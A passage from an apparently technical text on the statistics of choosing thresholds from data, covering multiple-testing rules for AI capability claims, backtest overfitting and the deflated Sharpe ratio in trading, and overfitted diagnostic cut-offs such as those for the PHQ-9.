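The second rule needs no correction. Suppose the model is dangerous in the chemical domain, meaning its true uplift there is at or above the threshold. The developer can declare the model safe only if the chemical upper bound falls below the threshold by chance, which happens at most 5% of the time with a 95% bound. Good results in the other domains can't raise that probability. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test, which accepts a claim only when all of its component tests support it.

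The same reasoning applies to the earlier example of 20 languages, each with an error limit of 5%. A team that will launch only if all 20 pass needs 59 error-free cases in each language. The larger figure of 117 is for a team that wants to make a separate claim about each language, for example to launch in whichever ones pass.

Amazon requires both kinds of uplift, which is also an intersection–union test, but this one protects against false alarms. Requiring both kinds needs no correction for multiple comparisons, although choosing any metric from a long list does.

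The two rules differ greatly when the true uplift is exactly at the threshold. Suppose scores on an 11-point scale have a standard deviation of 2 points, the true generative uplift is 1 point, and the groups are the size of Amazon's chemical groups. With a correction for 29 tests, a significance test would fail to flag the uplift about 65% of the time, while a rule based on upper bounds would declare it safe at most 5% of the time. The three domains in which Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift therefore haven't been shown to be safe under the stricter rule.

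That standard is hard for harmless models to meet. In the same example, a model with no uplift would have an upper bound below 1 point in one domain about 87% of the time. If the four domains were independent and of equal size, it would have one below 1 point in all four only about 56% of the time. If all 29 metrics also had to pass, a harmless model would often fail. A developer can avoid this by choosing one primary metric for each domain in advance, as the 51-language study did for each model. The developer must also fix the list of domains in advance, because the 5% guarantee no longer holds if the developer can drop a domain that fails.

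## Trading rules chosen by backtest

Developers rarely repeat a capability trial, so there is little evidence on how well a threshold chosen from one trial works in the next. Finance has much more evidence, because traders have long chosen thresholds from past prices and the market then produces new data every day.

A simple trading rule has an entry threshold, at which the trader opens a position, and an exit threshold, at which the trader closes it. Traders often choose these values with a backtest, a simulation of how a rule would have performed on past data. They usually compare rules by the Sharpe ratio:

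mean excess return / standard deviation of excess returns,

where the excess return is the return above that of a safe asset such as a government note. A rule with a mean excess return of 8% a year and a standard deviation of 16% has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Multiplying a daily Sharpe ratio by √252 gives the annual one, because a year has about 252 trading days.

### 901 pairs of thresholds

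*From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (Graziano, 2026) tests a rule for trading the shares of PepsiCo and Coca-Cola, whose prices have tended to move together. The rule is a bet that an unusual gap between the two prices will narrow. It opens a position when the gap is a set number of standard deviations from its normal level and closes the position when the gap has narrowed enough.

Graziano used prices from 2013 to 2018 to estimate the normal gap, then tested 901 pairs of entry and exit thresholds on the next five years. The best pair entered at 2.15 standard deviations and exited at 0.50. It produced only nine trades, which made $16,941 on $100,000 with an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.67.

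The same pair remained the best when Graziano varied the assumed trading cost from 0.05% to 0.50%. This is weak support for the pair, because every variation used the same five years of prices. Excluding February to April 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted the markets, was more informative. The same pair was still the best, but its Sharpe ratio fell to 0.28 and its profit to $5,759.

Graziano also ran three tests in which he chose thresholds on two years of data and applied them to the following year. The Sharpe ratios in the test years were 2.14, −0.07 and −0.50. He then applied the original pair of thresholds to prices from 2023 onwards. The rule opened one position, which never reached the exit threshold, and lost $28,131.

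Overfitting the thresholds may explain part of this failure, but the relationship between the two shares also changed. In the first period, a 1% rise in Coca-Cola's price went with a rise of about 1.7% in PepsiCo's. In the new data, the estimated relationship was slightly negative. We can't separate the effect of overfitting from that of this distribution shift using a single trade.

### The best of many worthless rules

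A rule with no skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured ratio varies by chance. With y years of data, the standard deviation of the measured annual ratio is about 1/√y. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give an approximation for the expected best ratio among N independent rules of this kind:

(1/√y) × [(1 − γ) × z(1 − 1/N) + γ × z(1 − 1/(N × e))].

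Here z(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p, γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. With ten rules and one year of data, the expected best ratio is 1.57.

Solving for y gives the minimum backtest length, the number of years at which the expected best Sharpe ratio among N worthless rules falls to a chosen level. If that level is an annual Sharpe ratio of 1, the minimum length is the square of the expression in square brackets.

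| Independent rules tried | Minimum backtest length |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 years |
| 45 | 5.0 years |
| 100 | 6.4 years |
| 1,000 | 10.6 years |

With five years of data, testing 45 worthless rules is enough to expect a best Sharpe ratio of 1. Bailey and colleagues write that testing more than 45 makes such a result almost guaranteed, which is too strong. A single worthless rule has a 1.3% chance of reaching 1 in five years, so the chance that at least one of 45 does is about 44%. The expected best ratio is still 1 because the best rule occasionally does much better.

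A longer backtest is no proof of skill either. Bailey and colleagues describe the minimum length as necessary but not sufficient.

They also generated 1,000 days of random prices and searched 8,800 monthly trading rules for the best one. The rules varied in the day of entry, the holding period, the size of loss that triggered an exit, and whether they bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A test that ignored the search gave a less than 1% probability that the true ratio was below zero, even though the prices were random.

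If the 8,800 rules had been independent, the expected best ratio would have been about 1.9. But many of them made nearly the same trades, and the best ratio was 1.27, about what 100 independent rules would produce on average. This comparison is rough because it relies on one simulation.

### Combinatorially symmetric cross-validation

Researchers usually guard against overfitting by checking the chosen rule on held-out data. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues object in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (2014) that researchers often already know how the market moved in the held-out period, that a short period gives a noisy result, and that the check doesn't account for how many rules the researcher tried. The last objection applies to reused or familiar data, but not when the researcher tests only the final rule on new data.

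Their alternative, combinatorially symmetric cross-validation, uses every part of the history both to choose a rule and to check it:

1. Build a matrix with a row for each period and a column for each of the N rules tried. Each cell holds the rule's profit or loss in that period.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, keeping the periods in order.
3. List every way of choosing half the blocks. With 16 blocks, there are 16!/(8! × 8!) = 12,870 ways.
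4. For each split, find the rule with the best Sharpe ratio on the chosen half, which is the in-sample half. Then find its rank r on the other half, counting from 1 for the worst rule to N for the best.
5. Compute the relative rank w = r/(N + 1) and its logit, ln(w/(1 − w)). The logit is negative when the winner ranks in the lower half.
6. Compute the share of splits with a logit of zero or less. This is the probability of backtest overfitting.

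The following invented example has four rules and four blocks. It ranks the rules by total profit instead of the Sharpe ratio to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Block | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Rule D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 4 | −1 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Total | 9 | 8 | 3 | 2 |

Rule A has the highest total, entirely because of block 1. There are six ways to choose two of the four blocks.

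| In-sample blocks | Winner | Its profit on the other blocks | Its rank there | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A | −1 | 1 | −1.39 |
| 1 and 3 | A | −1 | 2 | −0.41 |
| 1 and 4 | A | 0 | 1 | −1.39 |
| 2 and 3 | B | 4 | 3 | 0.41 |
| 2 and 4 | C | −2 | 1 | −1.39 |
| 3 and 4 | B | 4 | 3 | 0.41 |

For example, when blocks 1 and 2 are in-sample, A has the highest profit, 10. On blocks 3 and 4, A loses 1, while B makes 4, C makes 1 and D makes 3. A therefore has the lowest rank, 1, so w is 1/5 and the logit is ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. The logit is negative in four of the six splits, so the estimated probability of backtest overfitting is 67%.

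If all the rules are equally worthless and their results in different blocks are independent, the winner is as likely to rank in the lower half as in the upper half. The estimated probability of overfitting then averages 50%, so choosing the past winner is no better than choosing at random. For the best monthly rule on random prices, the estimate was 55%. Bailey and colleagues then added a real gain in the first days of each month and repeated the search. The best Sharpe ratio rose only slightly, to 1.54, but the estimated probability of overfitting fell to 13%. They suggest 5% as a customary limit, which is much stricter than requiring the selection to beat a random choice.

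The 12,870 splits all rearrange the same 16 blocks, so their number doesn't make the estimate precise. Bailey and colleagues calculate an error of less than one percentage point by treating the splits as if they were independent.

A rule can have a low estimated probability of overfitting and still lose money, if every rule loses and it reliably loses least. Conversely, if many rules are good and nearly identical, their ranks change at random and the estimate is high, even though any of them would work. Bailey and colleagues therefore recommend separately counting the splits in which the winner lost money on the other half. They also warn against choosing the rule with the lowest estimate, since that would overfit the check itself.

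### The deflated Sharpe ratio

A second correction adjusts the winner's own result. Bailey and Lopez de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, allow for both the number of rules tried and returns that do not follow a normal distribution. The calculation begins with a hurdle, the ratio that the best of N worthless rules would be expected to reach:

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) × z(1 − 1/N) + γ × z(1 − 1/(N × e))].

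V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials. The deflated Sharpe ratio is then

Φ((SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − s × SR + (k − 1)/4 × SR²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. SR is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period (per day, for daily data), T is the number of periods, s is the skewness of the returns and k is their kurtosis. Skewness measures whether large gains or large losses are more common, and kurtosis measures how often extreme returns of either kind occur. Normal returns have a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3.

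A rule might have an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 over five years of normally distributed daily returns. If the researcher tried no other rule, the hurdle is zero and the deflated Sharpe ratio is 98.7%. If it was the best of 45 independent rules, the hurdle is also 1 and the deflated Sharpe ratio is 50%. Reaching 95% after 45 trials would take an annual ratio of about 1.74. The price history is the same in both cases, so an investor who doesn't know the number of trials can't tell a strong result from an ordinary one.

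The 98.7% is the probability that a rule with a true Sharpe ratio at the hurdle would have scored lower, not the probability that this rule has skill. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists five common errors, including confusing these two probabilities and failing to adjust for multiple tests.

Researchers seldom report how many rules they tried, and hiding the failures can make worthless advice look excellent. Bailey and colleagues describe an adviser who tells half of a mailing list that the market will rise and the other half that it will fall. Each month, the adviser drops everyone who received the wrong forecast and splits the rest in the same way. If the list starts with 10,240 people, ten of them will have received ten correct forecasts in a row after ten months.

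People disagree about what counts as a trial. When a search program improves a rule step by step, Bailey and colleagues would enter only its final version in the cross-validation matrix. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, records every version the program evaluates. Recording every version is safer, because each intermediate result can steer the search towards chance patterns in the data.

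### Correlated trials, dependence and leakage

Neighbouring thresholds often trigger the same trades, so 901 pairs of thresholds amount to far fewer than 901 independent rules. Without the pandemic months, Graziano's best pair had a deflated Sharpe ratio of 42.3%, which implies an annualised hurdle of about 0.37. For 901 independent worthless rules, the hurdle would have been about 1.5. The actual hurdle was probably lower because similar rules have similar Sharpe ratios, which makes V small.

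Another approach is to group similar rules and count the groups. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) reduced 2,304 trials to nine groups. Over 179 months, the observed monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.09 and the hurdle was 0.11, so the deflated Sharpe ratio was 40%. *Learning low-frequency temporal patterns for quantitative trading* (2020) notes that deciding which trials are independent is difficult. A researcher could also choose the grouping after seeing the results. Anyone who lowers N this way should compute V between the groups, because a small V from all the individual trials already reflects their similarity.

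Returns may also depend on earlier returns. Bailey and colleagues simulated rules whose accumulated profit tended to drift back to its starting level, with half of any departure disappearing after about 138 observations. The rules that had done best tended to lose money afterward, because their gains reversed. In such markets, choosing the past winner can be worse than choosing at random.

Long blocks preserve some of this dependence. If four years of daily data are split into 16 blocks, each covers three months, so most patterns within a week or month stay intact. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) derives the uncertainty of a Sharpe ratio when turbulent days tend to follow one another. Neither long blocks nor this derivation helps if the market changes after the data ends.

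Cutting the history into blocks also creates a problem at the boundaries. Suppose a model makes a prediction every day, the researcher scores it by the return over the next five days, and the test period starts on day 101. The scores for days 96 to 100 then include returns from the test period. If those days remain in the data used to build the model, information from the test period leaks into the model.

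López de Prado's 2018 book *Advances in Financial Machine Learning* describes purged cross-validation, which removes days 96 to 100 from the model's training data. An embargo also removes some days just after the test period, because averages of recent prices on those days still include test prices.

Simulated markets allow a fair comparison of such methods because the researcher knows which patterns are real. Arian, Norouzi and Seco (2024), in *Backtest Overfitting in the Machine Learning Era*, found that a version of purged cross-validation that used many combinations of test blocks overfitted less than ordinary cross-validation. It also did better than the common practice of testing each rule on the next stretch of time.

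Bailey and colleagues tested their method in a range of simulations by comparing its estimated probability of overfitting with a theoretical value. The average error was 2.1 percentage points and the largest was 9.9, nearly always on the cautious side. However, they had adjusted every simulated rule to have an exact Sharpe ratio over the whole period, so a rule that did well in the first half had to do badly in the second. With 100 worthless rules, this adjustment pushed the probability of overfitting to nearly 100%, whereas it would average 50% with unadjusted noise. The accuracy figures may therefore not hold for real returns.

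Purging doesn't protect against a rule that uses future prices directly. Gencay deliberately built one that had a Sharpe ratio of 35 and passed both the deflated Sharpe ratio and the overfitting test, because its advantage appeared in every block and was too large to be luck. These methods detect lucky choices, but only an audit of the data and code can detect the use of future prices. Even a rule that passes can give different Sharpe ratios in different backtesting programs, according to *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026).

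### What happened after the backtests

Real trading rules usually did worse after they were chosen. Alpha Architect (2018), an investment firm, summarises a study of 215 strategies that global investment banks had developed and promoted. The median drop in performance from backtest to live use was 73%. Overfitting is one likely cause, but competition and changes in the market can also reduce returns.

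Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All that glitters is not gold*, examined 888 strategies from Quantopian, a website where people wrote and tested trading programs. Each strategy had at least six months of data from after the backtest. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. The gap between backtest and later performance also tended to be larger for strategies that their creators had backtested more often, as would be expected from overfitting.

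The 2.5% is weaker evidence of overfitting than it looks, because six-month returns are very noisy. If the true annual Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even knowing them exactly would explain only about 11% of the variation in six-month results. Rules that were backtested more tended to fall further short of their backtested results, which is stronger evidence of overfitting.

*Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) examined 97 company characteristics that earlier studies had found to predict share returns. Compared with the original sample periods, returns from trading on these characteristics were 26% lower between the end of the sample and publication, and 58% lower after publication. The 26% drop is an upper estimate of the effect of overfitting. The further drop after publication probably happened because investors read the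 research and traded on it.

Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023) are more favourable still in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* They studied 153 predictors in 93 countries and concluded that more than 80% replicated. They used a form of partial pooling in which one predictor's good performance counts as evidence for related predictors. Testing more related predictors can therefore strengthen the evidence, whereas under a Bonferroni correction it only raises the threshold for significance.

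A 26% decline leaves published predictors with most of their original return, while backtest results on Quantopian were almost useless for ranking strategies. These findings are compatible because many published predictors rest on decades of data and an economic argument, whereas someone on a trading website can try hundreds of thresholds in an afternoon.

### Language-model trading agents

Language models can now propose trading rules, backtest them and revise them without a person at each step, so many more trials can run before anyone sees a result. Gencay, Li, Kim, Cucuringu and Ma (2025) retested published strategies of this kind over two decades and more than 100 assets. The reported advantages shrank considerably, because the original tests had covered fewer assets and shorter periods.

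Gencay had two models, gpt-4.1 and claude-sonnet-5, search for trading rules on 453 US stocks and 39 exchange-traded funds, with up to 100 candidates per search. The models had access only to the data for choosing a rule. The system logged every candidate and used the count to set the hurdle for the deflated Sharpe ratio. As the search went on, the best ratio rose, but the hurdle rose faster. None of the rules passed the full evaluation, which included held-out periods of four and nine years, but buying and holding the market did.

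The rules that failed may still have had some value. A single prespecified rule with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs about 25 years of data to have an 80% chance of passing a one-sided test at the 5% level. In a nine-year test, it would fail more than half the time. Gencay likewise concludes that confirming moderate skill in a rule that trades infrequently takes decades of new data, unless the rule applies to many assets at once.

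*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), a test of strategies built on fast decision models, had only 139 days of test data. Its log contained 545 trials, which set the hurdle at a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or more than 4 annualized. No strategy came close to that hurdle, but very few real strategies would.

That hurdle may be too strict, because these strategies were fixed in advance. Gencay argues that a prespecified rule should face almost no deflation. If none of the 545 trials used the test days, a single prespecified strategy would still need a ratio of about 0.14 per day, or about 2.2 a year, to pass at the 5% level, so the short test remains the main obstacle. With the same test data, raising the number of trials from 545 to 1,620 lifts the deflated hurdle only from 0.26 to about 0.29.

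### Applying the matrix to an AI threshold

A team choosing a confidence threshold can build the same matrix, with blocks of test cases as rows and candidate thresholds as columns. Suppose the team has 1,600 labelled requests in 16 blocks of 100, and 50 candidate thresholds. Each cell could hold the number of requests handled correctly minus ten times the number handled wrongly. For each set of eight blocks, the team finds the threshold that scores best and then checks how it ranks on the other eight. If the best-scoring threshold ranks in the lower half in about half of the 12,870 splits, the data give little reason to prefer it.

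The matrix should have a column for every option the team considered. If the team also tried three ways of merging languages, the matrix needs 150 columns. Near-copies of a request must stay in the same block, just as they must stay together in any split.

The formula for the best of N rules also works for other noisy scores. In the table of 20 languages, each with a true error rate of 5%, each observed rate had a standard error of about 2.18 points. For N = 20, the expression in square brackets is 1.90, so the formula gives an expected worst observed rate of 5 + 1.90 × 2.18 = 9.1%, compared with the exact figure of 9.4%.

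However, ranks are less informative for AI thresholds than for trading rules. Thresholds of 0.80 and 0.81 treat nearly all requests the same way, so which one ranks higher may depend on one or two cases. In that situation a high probability of overfitting is harmless, so the team should also check how many points the winner scores below the best threshold on the other half.

Ranking thresholds with the matrix also doesn't show whether any of them meets an absolute limit. A threshold could beat all the others in every split and still get 8% of requests wrong when the limit is 5%. Learn then Test, or an upper bound on the error rate computed from held-out data, can check whether a threshold meets the limit.

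If the team forms blocks from different months or languages instead of at random, it can check whether a choice made on some months or languages carries over to the others. But no choice of blocks can replace new data.

AI teams can test their choices on new data more easily than traders can. A trader can't rerun the past five years and may wait decades for enough new returns, whereas an AI team can often label another 1,000 requests within weeks and test its chosen threshold on those.

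## Diagnostic cut-offs chosen from small samples

Medical studies often choose a threshold, called a cut-off, from data on fewer than 30 people who have the condition, and many never test it on new patients. For example, the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) asks nine questions about symptoms of depression and gives a score from 0 to 27. People who score at or above the cut-off, usually 10, need a clinical evaluation to find out whether they have depression.

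### Youden's index

To find a cut-off, researchers give the questionnaire to a group of people and interview them to establish who has major depression. Sensitivity is the share of people with depression who score at or above the cut-off. Specificity is the share of people without depression who score below it. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity and reduces specificity, so many studies combine the two in Youden's index:

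J = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

A useless test has a J of 0 and a perfect one has a J of 1. The researchers calculate J at every possible score and choose the cut-off where J is highest.

In a small sample, one person can change which cut-off looks best. Suppose that 10 of 100 participants have depression. Eight of them score 8 or more, and a ninth scores 6. Lowering the cut-off from 8 to 6 raises sensitivity from 80% to 90%, so Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) rises as long as fewer than 9 of the 90 people without depression score 6 or 7.

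### 4,000 simulated studies of the PHQ-9

*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) measured how much such choices vary by chance. The researchers pooled data from 100 studies with 44,503 participants, of whom 4,541 (10%) had major depression, and treated the pooled data as a complete population. In that population, J was highest at a cut-off of 8, with 80.4% sensitivity and 82.0% specificity. The researchers don't recommend 8 for clinical use, because their simplified analysis combined studies that used different kinds of interview to diagnose depression.

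They then drew 1,000 random samples of each of four sizes and chose the cut-off with the highest J in each sample. With 100 participants, the chosen cut-offs ranged from 2 to 21. Only 17% of samples gave the correct value of 8, and 45% gave a value within one point of it. With 1,000 participants, the cut-offs ranged from 5 to 11, with 33% of samples giving 8 and 79% giving a value within one point of it.

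The table shows the average error in the accuracy estimated from the samples, compared with the population's accuracy at a cut-off of 8. The last column shows the error when the cut-off was fixed at 8 for every sample instead of chosen separately for each one.

| Participants | Expected cases of depression | Error in sensitivity (points) | Error in specificity (points) | Error in sensitivity with the cut-off fixed at 8 (points) |
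|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | +6.4 | +0.6 | −0.8 |
| 200 | 20 | +4.9 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| 500 | 51 | +2.2 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| 1,000 | 102 | +1.8 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

Sensitivity estimates are less reliable than specificity estimates because few participants have depression. In a sample of 100, the standard error is about 13 points for sensitivity and 4 for specificity. An earlier study of another questionnaire, the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, found a similar pattern, with sensitivity overestimated on average by 7 points in samples of 100 and by 1 point in samples of 1,000.

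The 100 real studies had a median of 194 participants and 28 cases of depression, and their best cut-offs ranged from 3 to 18. Researchers often take such differences as evidence that their patients need a special cut-off. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires in which 76% found a best cut-off that differed from the standard. In 40% of those, the researchers recommended their own cut-off for their population.

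Chance could explain much of this variation, since samples from a single population varied just as widely. Large pooled analyses also found no substantial differences in accuracy between types of participant. But the best PHQ-9 cut-off was 10 in studies with semi-structured diagnostic interviews, which leave room for clinical judgement, and 8 in studies with fully structured ones.

### A poor cut-off and an inflated accuracy

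A cut-off chosen from a small sample may be far from the best one for the population, and the study may also overstate how accurate the cut-off is.

The table mixes these errors because it compares each sample's results at its own chosen cut-off with the population's results at a cut-off of 8. For example, specificity in samples with a chosen cut-off of 5 or lower was 16 to 17 points below the population value. Much of that gap is real, because such a low cut-off flags more people without depression.

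Adding the errors in sensitivity and specificity helps to separate the two problems. In the population, J is highest at a cut-off of 8, where it is 62.4 points. The average J estimated from samples of 100 was 7.0 points higher (6.4 + 0.6). Because of the winner's curse, the estimates of accuracy at each sample's own cut-off were therefore too high by at least 7 points on average.

Either error can occur without the other. Sensitivity estimates were too high on average even in the samples where 8 was selected as the cut-off. A study that fixed a poor cut-off of 15 in advance would estimate that cut-off's accuracy without this bias.

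Selective reporting also biases later reviews. If studies publish results only for the cut-offs that performed well, a high cut-off tends to be reported when the depressed participants happened to score high, so reviews overestimate its sensitivity. Levis and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the accuracy of every cut-off.

### The minimum p-value approach

A similar search can make a useless marker look important. Cancer researchers often divide patients into those with high and low values of a tumour marker and compare how long each group survives. Altman, Lausen and colleagues (1994), in *Dangers of Using "Optimal" Cutpoints in the Evaluation of Prognostic Factors*, examined a common way of choosing the dividing line, the minimum p-value approach:

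1. Use each observed value of the marker in turn as the cut-off.
2. Test whether survival differs between the two groups.
3. Choose the cut-off with the smallest p-value, and report that p-value.

*Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints* (Altman, 1998) reports that this procedure gives a p-value below 0.05 about 40% of the time even when the marker has no relationship with survival. Ten independent tests would produce at least one such p-value equally often. A study may try far more than ten cut-offs, but the rate is no higher because neighbouring cut-offs give nearly the same result, as with the trading thresholds.

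The correction treats the largest test statistic in the search as a statistic in its own right, called a maximally selected statistic. Miller and Siegmund worked out in 1982 how it behaves when the marker has no effect, and Lausen and Schumacher generalised their result in 1992. The corrected p-value is

φ(z) × (z − 1/z) × ln((1 − ε)²/ε²) + 4 × φ(z)/z.

Here ε is the share of patients at each end of the marker's range whose values the researchers exclude as cut-offs. The probability that a standard normal variable falls above z or below −z equals the smallest p-value, and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z.

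Holländer, Sauerbrei and Schumacher, in *Estimating the Effect of a Prognostic or Risk Factor after Selection*, applied the correction to 109 women with breast cancer. The marker was the share of tumour cells that were copying their DNA. After excluding the lowest and highest 10% of values, they found the smallest p-value, 0.007, at a cut-off of 10.7%. For this p-value, z = 2.697 and φ(z) = 0.0105, and ln(0.9²/0.1²) is 4.394. The first term of the correction is 0.0105 × 2.326 × 4.394 = 0.107 and the second is 0.016, so the corrected p-value is 0.123 and the result is no longer significant.

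A Bonferroni correction would have been much too strict because the tests were so similar. If the middle 80% of patients gave about 87 different cut-offs, the correction would have raised the p-value to 0.61.

Altman and colleagues also gave a simpler approximation for ε = 10% and a smallest p-value, p, between 0.0001 and 0.1:

−1.63 × p × (1 + 2.35 × ln p).

For p = 0.007, the result is 0.122.

To check the method, Holländer and colleagues shuffled the marker values among the patients 100 times, which removed any real relationship with survival. The smallest p-value was below 0.05 in 44 of the 100 shuffles, but the corrected p-value was below 0.05 in only 5.

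Searching for a cut-off also exaggerates the size of an effect and the certainty about it. In the original data, patients above the cut-off had an estimated 2.37 times the risk of relapse, a second cancer or death, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.27 to 4.43. Holländer and colleagues reduced the estimate to 2.10 to correct for how the cut-off was chosen. When they repeated the search in resampled data to measure the uncertainty, the interval widened to 0.74 to 5.97, which includes 1, meaning no effect.

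Altman's letter applied the correction to a published study of two breast cancer markers. The first marker's p-value rose from 0.0224 to 0.29. The second marker's, which the study had called the strongest predictor of relapse, rose from 0.0028 to 0.06.

Correcting the p-value doesn't make the cut-off itself more reliable. Altman cites a pooled analysis of another breast cancer marker, cathepsin D, in which 11 studies had used cut-offs ranging from 24 to 78. He suggests combining the raw data without any cut-off.

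Testing many markers adds a second search to the search for a cut-off. Chalkidou, O'Doherty and Marsden (2015), in *False Discovery Rates in PET and CT Studies with Texture Features*, reviewed 15 studies that used patterns in medical scans to predict the outcome of cancer. The average study had 44 patients and tested 38 hypotheses. Where a study had searched for the best cut-off, the reviewers corrected each p-value for that search and then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure across the markers. None of the studies they could correct, whether for both searches or for multiple markers alone, still had a significant result. When they replaced the scan measurements of 21 patients with random numbers, about 10% of the random variables appeared to predict survival.

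### Bootstrap optimism correction

A bootstrap estimates how much a study overstates accuracy by repeating the whole choice on resampled data. Iba, Shinozaki and colleagues (2021), in *Re-evaluation of the comparative effectiveness of bootstrap-based optimism correction methods*, describe the most widely used version, which Frank Harrell introduced for prediction models. For a cut-off, it works as follows:

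1. Choose the cut-off with the highest J in the original sample and record that J.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the original participants, with replacement, so that some people appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Choose the best cut-off again in this resample and record its J there.
4. Apply the resample's cut-off to the original sample and record its J there.
5. Subtract the second of these J values from the first. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, often 1,000 or more, and average the differences. This average is the optimism.
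6. Subtract the optimism from the original J.

For example, the best cut-off in the original sample might have a J of 0.70. If the cut-offs chosen in the resamples have an average J of 0.74 in their own resamples and 0.66 in the original sample, the optimism is 0.08 and the corrected J is 0.62.

The researchers need to choose the cut-off again in step 3. If they used the original cut-off in every resample, its J would average about 0.70 there as well, and the estimated optimism would be close to zero. They also need to repeat any other choice they made from the data, such as which metric to use or which subgroups to merge. *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, a study of suicide risk, set its thresholds again in each of 500 resamples but kept the model settings chosen on the full data, so the correction could miss optimism from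 that choice.

The correction can remove most of one model's apparent advantage over another. Iba and colleagues compared two models for predicting death within 30 days of a heart attack, using data on 2,188 patients. They measured how often each model gave a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. The model with 17 predictors scored 0.832 and the one with 8 scored 0.819, but after correction the scores were 0.811 and 0.810.

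The bootstrap also shows how unstable a cut-off is. In *cutpointr*, Thiele and Hirschfeld (2020) used a questionnaire about suicidal thoughts to identify which of 532 people had attempted suicide. The best cut-off was 2, with a J of 0.75, and 777 of 1,000 resamples gave the same cut-off. They then tested each resample's cut-off on the people left out of it. The median J fell from 0.76 in the resamples to 0.72 among those left out.

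Splitting the data by sex made the results much less stable, probably because few of the 36 people who had attempted suicide were men. Among the people left out, J averaged 0.78 for women and 0.48 for men, with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.25.

The bootstrap has limits in very small samples. A resample contains about 63% of the original participants on average, so testing its cut-off on the original sample is not a fully independent check. In simulations by Iba and colleagues, the bootstrap worked well with about ten or more events per predictor but was biased with fewer. Neither the bootstrap nor repeated splits of the language data can show that the original sample was unusual.

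Correcting the reported accuracy doesn't change the chosen cut-off. A more stable cut-off has to be chosen differently, such as by averaging the best cut-offs from many resamples or fitting a smooth curve to J. In simulations with normally distributed scores, Thiele and Hirschfeld found that a method that assumes normal distributions was about as accurate with 30 people as the usual search was with 1,000. It failed with skewed scores, and the PHQ-9 scores of people without depression are strongly skewed. *Bias in sensitivity and specificity* (2008) likewise found that more robust methods reduced bias but did worse when their assumptions were wrong.

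### New patients and a frozen cut-off

A study of new patients can check a cut-off more directly, provided that the researchers don't change it:

1. Write down the cut-off, the type of patient and the diagnostic interview before collecting any data.
2. Calculate how many people with and without the condition the study needs.
3. Recruit new patients and apply the cut-off unchanged.
4. Report sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, whatever the result.

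Estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 points takes about 246 people with the condition. If 10% of patients have it, the study needs about 2,460 participants. The median PHQ-9 study, with 28 cases, could estimate sensitivity only to within about 15 points.

The result is free from the winner's curse, as with any held-out data. If the new patients come from another hospital, the study can also show that the cut-off works less well there, which a bootstrap of the original data can't do. If the new J is disappointing, comparing it with the bootstrap-corrected value helps to explain why. If the two are close, the original estimate was probably just too high. If the new J is far lower, chance or a difference between the settings must account for the rest of the drop.

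Testing only one cut-off on new patients doesn't show whether another would have been better. If the researchers switch to the best cut-off in the new data, those data become tuning data. Accuracy doesn't show whether screening improves patients' health. Levis and colleagues note that trials haven't yet established a benefit from screening for depression.

### Reporting guidelines

Under STARD 2015, the main reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies, researchers should explain their choice of cut-off and state whether it was prespecified or exploratory. They can still report the best-looking cut-off from their own data if they label the choice as exploratory. They should also explain how they determined the sample size, which most studies of depression questionnaires don't calculate in advance. TRIPOD, the corresponding guideline for prediction models, recommends correcting for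 optimism with methods such as the bootstrap.

In *A tailored fit that doesn’t fit all*, Arredondo Montero (2025) reviewed the literature on what he calls threshold overfitting. He found that studies frequently choose and evaluate a threshold on the same data, and that reviewers often rate these studies as having a low risk of bias. QUADAS-2, the checklist reviewers use, includes a question about whether the threshold was prespecified, but some answer yes merely because the study states one. Arredondo Montero recommends that researchers declare whether they prespecified the threshold, justify it, validate it on independent data and report results across all thresholds. He also recommends that reviewers apply the checklist more strictly.

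### Local cut-offs from stated costs

Cut-offs can still reasonably differ between sites. *Hierarchical biomarker thresholding* (2025) argues that a cut-off suits only the site where researchers set it unless they recalibrate it, because the prevalence of a disease (the share of patients who have it) and the distribution of scores vary between sites.

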